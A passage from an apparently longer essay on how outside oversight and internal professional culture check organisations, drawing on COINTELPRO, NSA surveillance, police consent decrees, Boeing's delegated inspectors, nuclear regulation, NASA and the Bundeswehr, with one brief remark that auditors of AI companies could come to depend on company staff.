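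Even a well-taught officer needs a way to know which orders are lawful. In 2018, when President Trump suggested that troops at the Mexican border might shoot at migrants who threw rocks, military leaders and analysts quickly pointed out that this would be illegal. They could rely on established military law, which American officers knew courts would enforce. Joyce argues that weak democracies, where foreign instructors do most of their teaching about norms, usually lack such institutions. A Liberian captain may have learned that he must refuse unlawful orders, but he may have no independent court or military lawyer to tell him whether a particular order is unlawful.

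## Whether outsiders can see enough to hold an organisation to account

A Liberian captain who has no independent court to advise him also has no court that might punish him. But even strong courts can punish only conduct that somebody discovers. Under the compliance rule, a heavy penalty deters nobody if the chance of detection is close to zero.

The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm", which Feaver applied to armies, come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article about why American legislators seemed to neglect their duty to supervise government agencies. In a police patrol, "at its own initiative, Congress examines a sample of executive agency activities" to find and correct violations (quoted in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). With a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and acts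 when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because a patrol spends much of its time on conduct nobody objects to and misses many violations by checking only a sample. A complaint directs legislators to a problem that some voter cares about, and they get the credit for fixing it.

Oversight that relies on complaints works only if victims know what happened and who did it. If the Department of Agriculture wrongly stops a farmer's payment, he notices and can ring his congressman. But a woman whose marriage breaks up after her husband receives an anonymous letter may never suspect that a government agency wrote it. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the final report of the Senate's Church Committee, contrasts covert actions like this with the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, who at least knew what the government was doing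 and could challenge it in court. Secrecy also keeps away the interest groups that would normally complain. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) cites a 1992 article in which Mary Sturtevant, who worked for that committee, wrote that it depended on the agencies for information because few constituents both had legitimate access to secret programmes and wanted to report on them.

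### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), under director J. Edgar Hoover, ran secret programmes to disrupt American political groups. It called them COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". They began with the Communist Party and spread to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions, according to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976). Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. The Bureau also targeted Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which it listed as a "hate group".

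The FBI's internal controls did little to restrain this. Supervisors weighed the riskier proposals but asked only whether the disruption was worth the harm. The Bureau's inspectors checked that field offices were pursuing the programmes efficiently, and the official in charge of inspection testified that he did not look into the programmes' "propriety". When the committee asked George Moore, who ran the racial intelligence section, whether anyone had discussed the programmes' legality, he replied, "No, we never gave it a thought." These men had professional pride and were sure they were protecting the country. Herman Finer called this kind of zeal overfeasance.

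Some outsiders had received hints of the Bureau's activities, so the overseers' ignorance was partly Hoover's doing and partly their own. In 1958 Hoover told the attorney general that the Bureau had a programme to promote "disruption within the ranks" of the Communist Party, and his briefing papers for secret sessions of a House subcommittee gave more detail. His letters to the executive branch left out the techniques most likely to injure people, and the Church Committee found no record that any recipient asked for more. Ramsey Clark, attorney general in 1967, received a ten-page memorandum that mentioned provoking scandal inside the Klan, but thought he had probably not read it. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it.

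Anti-war activists exposed the programmes by breaking into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971. They took about 1,000 pages, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. Some carried the word COINTELPRO, which nobody outside the Bureau knew. The FBI ended the programmes seven weeks later, citing "security reasons". Carl Stern, an NBC television reporter, saw the word COINTELPRO and sued for more documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released the first of them in December 1973, seventeen years after the programmes began.

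Two official inquiries then examined the same conduct and reached very different conclusions. In 1974 a Justice Department committee under Henry Petersen worked from FBI summaries that left out the targets' names, which made it hard to see what an action had done to anybody. It found the interference with free speech "insubstantial" and advised against a criminal investigation. The Church Committee's staff studied more than 20,000 pages of the Bureau's own documents, questioned many of the agents and interviewed some of the targets. They concluded that the Bureau had conducted a "sophisticated vigilante operation". The inquiries differed in more than access, because Petersen's committee included FBI agents and his department had to work with the Bureau every day.

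The senators could not see everything either. When they asked about similar actions after April 1971, the FBI first reported none and later found two. The committee discovered a third. The Bureau had more than 500,000 case files, and nobody could say what a search of all of them would find.

The Church Committee found that other agencies had hidden their conduct more directly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a paper for President Nixon that acknowledged opening mail was illegal but falsely claimed it had stopped.

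The penalties were slight, and nobody went to prison for COINTELPRO. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins in the early 1970s, but President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year. In 1986 a judge awarded the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 for the FBI's break-ins, informers and disruption.

### Permanent committees and a secret court

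After the inquiry, Congress set up permanent oversight of the intelligence agencies. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Until then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes, Congress had generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret to decide whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. The judges normally heard only the government's side.

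The US congressional intelligence committees have access that ordinary citizens lack, but not always the means to use it. Ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Amy Zegart argued that the committees had too little expertise and too little power over the agencies' budgets. According to an article in War on the Rocks, only some of the committees' staff may see any given programme, so often fewer than ten can examine it. The committees must also negotiate for documents with the agencies they oversee.

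The most severe test of these arrangements began in October 2001, when the National Security Agency (NSA) started collecting records of Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The intelligence committees also knew about the programme, so the overseers could see it, and they had some control over it. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of some 17,800 telephone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard of suspicion. This had gone on for more than two and a half years. The department told the court, and for about six months the judges made the NSA seek their approval for each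 search of the records.

The public got confirmation of the programme only in June 2013, almost twelve years after the collection began, when Edward Snowden, a contractor who had copied NSA files, gave a court order to the *Guardian*. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, had warned for two years that the government was reading the law in a way that would shock people, but the secrecy rules stopped him from saying how. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly", and Wyden could not say publicly that he knew this was wrong.

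Snowden's disclosure let outsiders act. Customers of the telephone company named in the order could show that the government had their records, so they had standing to sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and in June Congress voted to end it. The government charged Snowden with espionage but prosecuted nobody for the collection or for Clapper's answer.

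E-International Relations classes the NSA revelations as a fire alarm and says members of the intelligence committees routinely become "cheerleaders or ostriches". That is too harsh on Wyden, and it misses how the NSA case differed from COINTELPRO. Hoover's agents had acted on their own authority, while the NSA had the approval of the court and the president, so civilian control in the narrow sense largely held. The weakness was that nobody had argued against the government before the judges, and when opponents finally could, the government lost. Congress has since let the court appoint outside lawyers to make such arguments.

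In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began an inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, after the *New York Times* revealed that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA made the committee's staff read agency documents on computers in a building the CIA controlled. In January 2014 CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review the agency did not mean to share, and CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the committee.

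This time the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about a search within days, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described it publicly in March. Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained or arranged access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and a board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline. The committee still finished its work. It had obtained more than six million pages, and in December 2014 it published a summary concluding that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about its interrogations. With enough documents and several years to read them, the committee could evidently find out a great deal, although it started looking only after a newspaper report.

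### Police forces

Alarms should work better for policing, because people usually know when an officer has beaten them. Many American cities have civilian review boards to hear such complaints. In a 2006 report for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, Matthew Hickman compared large police departments with and without boards. Departments with a board received 11.9 complaints about the use of force per 100 officers in 2002, and those without received 6.6. Investigators upheld 6 per cent of the complaints in departments with a board and 11 per cent in those without. We cannot tell from these figures whether boards reduce misconduct, since a board may encourage people to complain, or a city may create one because its police are violent.

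Complaining also takes effort. The economist Bocar Ba found that people in Chicago were less likely to complete a complaint the further they lived from the office where they had to sign a sworn statement. And many boards cannot punish anyone. New York's board investigates complaints and can prosecute an officer at a disciplinary trial, but the police commissioner decides the penalty. In 2014 Officer Daniel Pantaleo put Eric Garner in a chokehold while arresting him, and Garner died. A bystander filmed it, so the chokehold was known about immediately, but the commissioner did not dismiss Pantaleo until five years later, after the board had prosecuted the case.

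There is better evidence for court-supervised reform, which resembles a patrol. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate a police force for a pattern of unlawful conduct and sue it. Many cities settle by accepting a consent decree, a list of reforms that a judge can enforce. An independent monitor usually visits the department, reads its files and reports to the judge. Li Sian Goh, in *Going Local* (2020), found that consent decrees with court-appointed monitors were associated with about 29 per cent fewer killings by police. Federal investigations that did not lead to such supervision showed no comparable effect. Zachary Powell and colleagues (2017) found a modest fall in civil rights lawsuits in 23 places with decrees.

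Neither study could assign decrees at random. The government tends to step in when a department's record is at its worst, and exceptionally bad years would probably be followed by better ones anyway. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. But Goh's comparison between kinds of intervention is useful because all these departments had attracted federal attention, and the improvement appeared in the ones that somebody kept checking.

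It is less certain whether reforms made under court supervision last. Researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice found in 2005 that most of Pittsburgh's reforms had survived soon after the court released the police from its decree. Joshua Chanin (2015), who followed several departments for longer, found mixed results, with some gains fading after the monitors left. Supervision also depends on who runs the Justice Department. In May 2025 the department abandoned proposed decrees for Minneapolis and Louisville, where its own investigators had reported unlawful policing less than three years before.

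### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Governments often lack enough experts to check a technical industry, and one solution is to use the industry's own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that American aircraft are safe, has had the power to delegate some of this work since the 1920s. Under rules from 2005 it can authorise a whole company to carry out inspections and approve designs on its behalf, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. The engineers and inspectors who do the work are Boeing employees, but while they act for the FAA, the law treats them as separate from the company and requires them to act independently of it.

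Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it certified the aircraft, partly because Boeing gave it information in fragments. Investigators for the House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of such employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

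The FAA had the right to ask Boeing for information, but the roughly forty FAA staff who supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers relied on those employees to know what to ask about. Auditors of AI companies could easily come to depend on the companies' own employees in the same way.

The sanctions were heavier than in the intelligence cases but fell mainly on the company. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for twenty months in the United States. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot.

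Congress also ordered a review of Boeing's safety management, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. They saw a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and many employees did not know what the company's safety programmes were for. Interviewees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. The experts asked for evidence of a commitment to safety above all other priorities, but found none that matched Boeing's own descriptions.

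Boeing had reorganised the delegated staff since the crashes, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. But the company still set these employees' pay and ranked them for furlough, so it could punish them for being difficult. Managers who decided on promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports. Executives had weaker incentives to care about such problems, since product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual bonus for 2022.

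The panel had unusually good access, but with limits. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements that kept proprietary material out of their report, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. People may also complain more freely after a scandal, so it is hard to say how far the culture had failed to change. The panel had nearly finished its work when, in January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that held the cover in place.

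The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, although the experts had allowed six months. In remarks published in April, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, said that interference with the delegated staff was continuing (Senator Cantwell's office, 2024). By September, the FAA had accepted all 53 recommendations, including seven addressed to it alone and two addressed to it and Boeing together, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

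A year later the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated powers to approve an aircraft so that the company could deliver it on time, although the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. The proposed fine was worth about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production, which it held at 38 aircraft a month from early 2024 until October 2025, was a stronger sanction. In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which the agency had done itself for years. The company and the agency would issue them in alternate weeks.

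### What overseers need

An outside check can fail at several stages. Suppose employees notice 80 per cent of violations and report 30 per cent of those they notice, and the overseer understands and pursues half of the reports. The overseer will then act on only 12 per cent of violations. Better experts could at most double that figure, while a company that frightened all its staff into silence would reduce it to zero, however good the experts were. This calculation leaves out patrols, which do not wait for a report, but they also need someone to tell them where to look.

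Informants must also be believable. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue that expert officials cannot always mislead legislators, but that oversight is not always enough. In their theory, a legislator learns more from an informant who shares her aims or would face a penalty for lying. The Navy official who smeared the B-36 bomber shared few of Congress's aims and tried to avoid any penalty by writing anonymously.

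The threat of punishment can discourage agencies from repeating infractions that have been discovered. Brian Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, studied more than 14,000 infractions by federal agencies and found that those that received a congressional hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. He argues that hearings work because officials believe Congress may follow them with sanctions. Committees choose which infractions to examine, so part of the difference may arise because they choose problems that agencies can easily fix. The study also covers only infractions that somebody had already found, so it provides little evidence about agencies that conceal their conduct.

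Informants have often had the least protection where overseers needed them most. The burglars who took FBI files in Media, Pennsylvania, risked prison, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013. In aviation, by contrast, employees can report errors confidentially under agreements in which the company and the regulator promise not to punish most honest mistakes. The FAA panel found that Boeing had such an agreement with the machinists' union in Washington state but that some of its other sites had none, and it recommended extending the agreement to every site.

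## Whether outside checks weaken or strengthen internal culture

In aviation, the promise not to punish honest mistakes is based on the assumption that most employees want the aircraft to be safe and that fear keeps them from reporting problems. Defenders of professional ethos extend this reasoning to oversight in general, arguing that people who are distrusted become less trustworthy. On this view, an officer whom inspectors treat as a likely cheat stops seeing honesty as his own responsibility, so he does what they measure and neglects the rest. Defenders of oversight reply that culture weakens without outside pressure, because there is always a schedule to meet and each shortcut that causes no harm makes the next one easier to take. People may resent being inspected and still grow careless when nobody inspects them, so both sides could be right.

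### An experiment on distrust

Economists call the first effect crowding out, meaning that an outside incentive displaces an inner motive. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested it with a game played for money. An agent started with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters doubled the gift, so giving 25 left the agent with 95 and earned the principal 50. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to require a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

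A selfish agent gives nothing if the principal leaves him free and only the minimum if she imposes one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose it. But most agents were more generous than that. When the minimum was 5 points, they gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if controlled, so control halved the principal's income. With a minimum of 10 the averages were 23 and 17.5, and with a minimum of 20 they were nearly equal. Control stopped the meanest agents from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have freely. Most of those who gave less said they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust.

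Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 people in all. They too found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel much of the benefit of control. The hidden costs outweighed the benefits in a further experiment with 228 people, where everyone received a flat fee whatever they chose. People may therefore overstate their resentment of control when acting on it doesn't reduce their pay. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

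The reaction also depends on who imposes the control. *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, by De Chiara and colleagues, found that people resist control more when it comes from their direct superior than from someone higher up. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports lower hidden costs when a rule restricts all agents in advance than when a principal restricts one individual. These findings mildly favour outside checks, since a regulator is a distant authority and mostly applies general rules. But the experiments used brief laboratory encounters between people who had no professional ethos formed over years.

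Experiments in real workplaces support both sides. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, worked with a German bakery chain whose staff had to record, among other things, whether they had smiled at customers. The chain removed two unpopular checklists from a randomly chosen half of its 145 shops. Sales in those shops rose by 2.7 per cent without a measurable increase in waste, theft or bad service, and staff reported more trust in the company. All of the gain came from shops where regional managers had predicted that removal would work. Unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because the lists had helped them. The chain later abolished one list everywhere and brought back the other, which helped shifts to coordinate.

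Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a call-centre company that varied how often it checked its employees' work. Many employees cheated more when the company checked less, but a substantial proportion behaved the same either way. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general. An employer who treats people well may therefore need fewer checks, but would be unwise to remove them all.

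### How much ethos inspection would have to destroy

The compliance rule from agency theory shows how large crowding out must be before more inspection reduces compliance. As before, an officer gains 10 by shirking, but his ethos (e) is worth 3 to him. With a 0.5 chance of detection (p), his expected penalty is 8, which outweighs his net gain of 7, so he complies. Then the government sends more inspectors, who raise p to 0.6, and he resents them so much that e falls to 0. He now gains 10 by shirking and expects a penalty of 9.6, so he shirks despite the extra inspection.

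This result requires the officer to lose nearly all his ethos. With p at 0.6 he would still comply as long as e stayed above 0.4. If crowding out is as modest as the replications suggest, it would not change his decision.

The danger is greater in work that inspectors cannot see. Suppose the same officer could gain 2 by shading a report that nobody can check. Because p is 0, only his ethos restrains him, so he reports honestly when e is 3 and shades the report if e falls to 1. Heavy inspection of visible work could therefore improve every figure the inspectors collect while the hidden work gets worse. The experiments provide little evidence about this, since researchers also find it hard to measure what nobody can check.

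### Nuclear power's two overseers

Nuclear power in the United States is the main example of internal culture and outside checks supporting each other. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise their own standards. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the "surprising success" of this self-regulation. The companies were hostages in the sense that each one's future depended on the worst-run plant, since another bad accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

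INPO works mainly by peer review. About every two years, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching crews at work and questioning them. The team then reports to the company's chief executive. According to slides presented in 2011 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, the aim is excellence rather than compliance with regulations, and the industry helps develop the standards but INPO makes the final decision. INPO also grades each plant, which affects the company's insurance premiums, and chief executives learn at an annual conference how their plants compare. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to speak freely but means the public cannot judge the reports.

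Unlike INPO, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to shut down. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry has given INPO "ample authority" to press members for change, but an embarrassed chief executive can still ignore INPO. This happened at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation.

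In March 1987, after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors that management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left. INPO had understood the problem more than two years before the NRC acted, but the company's leaders changed only after the shutdown had begun to cost them money. Without the NRC, Peach Bottom would probably have gone on as before, and the NRC acting alone might have treated the sleeping operators as an isolated disciplinary matter.

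The case attracted attention again after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing eleven workers. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, and its former head, Zack Pate, testified to the commission that investigated the disaster (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any similar body for the oil industry would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Safety is not proprietary* also called for both better government oversight and a transformed safety culture. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that neither industry can operate without government permission, so companies have reason to fear what the government will do if a competitor blunders. The oil companies created a safety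 centre in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for them.

American reactors became much more reliable in the two decades after Three Mile Island. They produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and nearly 90 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. This fits the claim that INPO and the NRC strengthened the industry's culture, but other changes in those years may also have contributed: the NRC tightened its technical rules, and better operators bought weak plants.

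### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the reactor from overheating.

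The warning signs included air filters inside the building, which clogged with rust and boric acid so fast that staff had to change them every day or two instead of every month. Workers had also seen acid deposits on the lid at several refuellings, but had left some in place because cleaning and inspecting the lid properly would have prolonged the shutdown. The company, FirstEnergy, had come to treat the deposits as routine, and it gave the NRC misleading information about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid.

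Outsiders missed the hole partly because the plant had a good reputation. Davis-Besse had recovered from a serious incident in 1985, and the NRC considered it a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. NRC inspectors knew of some of the deposits but did not understand what they meant. INPO's visiting teams also missed the damage. Two overseers provide less protection than they seem to when both rely on the company's records and reputation.

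The NRC also hesitated to use its strongest power. In the autumn of 2001, after inspectors had found cracked nozzles at similar plants, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to run until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company a financial loss had strongly influenced the decision. A regulator that rarely closes plants lowers q in the compliance rule, even if its legal powers stay the same.

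Afterwards the NRC kept the plant shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, and fined the company $5.45 million. INPO told every member company to study the case, and both organisations began to examine safety culture more directly. The safety culture at Davis-Besse had decayed under two sets of inspectors, so outside checks are not enough to preserve one, though the inspection that exposed the hole took place because the NRC had demanded it.

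### Organisations that rarely fail

From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They spent long periods on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a Californian nuclear plant. On carriers' flight decks, they found that a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong, and that in an emergency decisions passed to whoever knew most, whatever his rank. Officers rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land, and later commended the sailor in front of the crew.

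This is some of the best evidence for professional ethos, because no outsider could watch every tool on the deck. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, and careless organisations may have had similar customs. Outsiders also scrutinised the chosen organisations closely. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, for example, sends its own examiners aboard nuclear-powered carriers, and they can declare a crew unfit to operate its reactors.

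Scott Sagan came to a less hopeful conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. The units he studied were disciplined, proud and strongly loyal, but they also had reason to hide errors that might embarrass them, and loyalty to comrades made the errors easier to hide. A culture that encourages people to admit mistakes to one another does not necessarily encourage them to tell outsiders.

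### NASA's engineers and the Columbia board

Few organisations took more pride in their technical work than NASA, the American space agency. Yet it twice lost a space shuttle and its crew of seven to a fault that its engineers knew about. In January 1986 *Challenger* exploded after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the accident to "normalisation of deviance", in which each flight that survived a damaged seal made the damage look more acceptable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the accident as a classic failure to bring together what people in different parts of an organisation knew about a risk.

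The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing at launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. The investigation board, led by Admiral Harold Gehman, found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which it had pictures. The original design requirements did not allow this, but after so many safe landings managers thought of foam loss as a maintenance problem.

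While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and managers turned down or cancelled the requests. The board observed that managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Without photographs, the engineers could not prove that it was unsafe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave danger and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He later explained that engineers were not supposed to write to people far above them.

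The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the loss of the shuttle in 2003 as the foam that struck its wing. Safety staff relied on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check, and they said little at important meetings. NASA also had an outside safety panel, but it could only advise. Its departing chairman told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so worried about the shuttle.

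The board therefore asked for an independent technical authority, modelled partly on the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements and alone decide whether to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need the agreement of engineers whose careers he did not control. The authority would be an outside check on the shuttle programme but not on NASA as a whole, because NASA's administrator would still command everyone involved.

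NASA eventually gave this role to engineers at its own field centres, which made them less separate than the board had wanted. Even so, dissent became harder to overlook. Before a launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer formally opposed flying because of the remaining danger from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them in writing. The shuttle returned safely, which does not prove him right, but this time the person with the authority to accept the risk did so knowingly.

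### Germany's citizen in uniform

NASA added a check after its culture had failed, whereas West Germany tried to build a check and a culture together when it founded a new army, the Bundeswehr, in 1955. Professional pride had not kept earlier German armies loyal to a democracy, and many Germans did not want an army at all. Wolf von Baudissin, a former Wehrmacht officer, developed the doctrine of *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership". Its ideal is the citizen in uniform, a soldier who obeys because he understands and accepts what he defends.

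Under this doctrine, soldiers have the same rights as other citizens except where service requires limits. They can vote, join a party or a union, and stand for election. Officers must explain the purpose of orders where they can and teach their soldiers about politics and law. Soldiers must refuse an order that would be a crime to carry out, and they cannot be punished for refusing one that violates human dignity. They therefore have written rules, backed by courts, on when to disobey, a subject that American instructors mostly avoided with the Liberian army.

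In 1956 West Germany's parliament amended the constitution to create a commissioner for the armed forces, whom parliament elects for five years. Soldiers may write to the commissioner without telling their superiors, who may not punish them for it. They must sign their names, but the commissioner can keep their names confidential. The commissioner can demand files from the defence ministry, visit any unit without warning and refer cases to prosecutors. The commissioner also publishes a report every year, but cannot give orders or punish anyone, and depends on parliament, the ministry and the courts to act.

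From 2018 to 2022 the office received roughly 2,300 to 2,800 petitions a year, in a force of a little over 180,000. Many were about pay, promotion, housing or equipment. As with complaints about the police, a rise in petitions does not necessarily mean that conduct has worsened. Routine complaints are also useful because a soldier who has had help from the office with his housing may be more willing to write to it about a brutal sergeant.

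Not all officers welcomed the doctrine. In 1963 a recruit died after a punishing march at Nagold, where instructors had been mistreating trainees. The next year the commissioner, Hellmuth Heye, a former admiral, warned in a magazine that the army was in danger of becoming a state within the state. The uproar drove him from office. In 1969 a senior general, Hellmut Grashey, described *Innere Führung* as a mask that the army could now take off. His remark suggests that some commanders had complied with the doctrine without believing in it, and that the ethos might have faded if parliament had left them to maintain it.

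The most serious recent failure was in the special forces command, known by its German initials KSK. At a farewell party for a company commander in 2017, guests reportedly gave Hitler salutes and played right-wing rock music. The public learned of it because a woman who had attended told journalists. In May 2020, police found a rifle, explosives and thousands of rounds of ammunition at the home of a KSK sergeant. That year the military counter-intelligence service opened 477 new investigations of suspected right-wing extremists across the armed forces, compared with 363 in 2019. Part of the rise may be due to the service searching harder. But one of the service's own officers had passed information about the sergeant's case to people in the KSK.

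The KSK had qualities Huntington admired, including rare skill, intense pride and distance from civilian life. Its members also depended on one another for their lives, which made it hard to report a comrade. Its commander had let soldiers hand back missing ammunition with no questions asked. An amnesty suits honest mistakes, as in aviation, but this one could also protect thieves. A captain finally wrote to the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, describing a culture of blind obedience in which superiors ignored or tolerated extremism. In the summer of 2020 she disbanded one of the KSK's combat companies and gave the rest until the autumn to show that they could reform.

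## When the civilian authority abuses its power

Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer used her power over the KSK against soldiers who threatened the democratic order. A minister who sympathised with those soldiers could have used the same power to protect them and ruin the captain who reported them. In the compliance rule, a higher chance of punishment makes officers more likely to obey bad orders as well as good ones, so the value of outside control depends on who holds it.

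### The limits of the right to be wrong

The case for letting civilians be wrong rests on elections. Voters can remove a president who makes a bad decision about war, but not a general who blocks a good one. An officer who overrules the president because he is sure he knows better also makes it easier for the next officer, who may be mistaken, to do the same. Faculti (2023), introducing an interview with the political scientist Ronald Krebs, calls the right to be wrong an influential model of democratic civil-military relations. The model protects bad judgment, but it assumes that the civilians hold office lawfully and that voters will get a chance to remove them, so it can't justify an order to seize ballot boxes.

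The clearest limit on obedience is an unlawful order. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one risks a court martial later ruling that it was. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. He said he had been following orders, but the military appeal court upheld the conviction, because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that killing unarmed captives was unlawful. A captain whom the president sends into a city over the governor's objections has a harder judgement to make, because whether that order is lawful may depend on a statute that judges disagree about.

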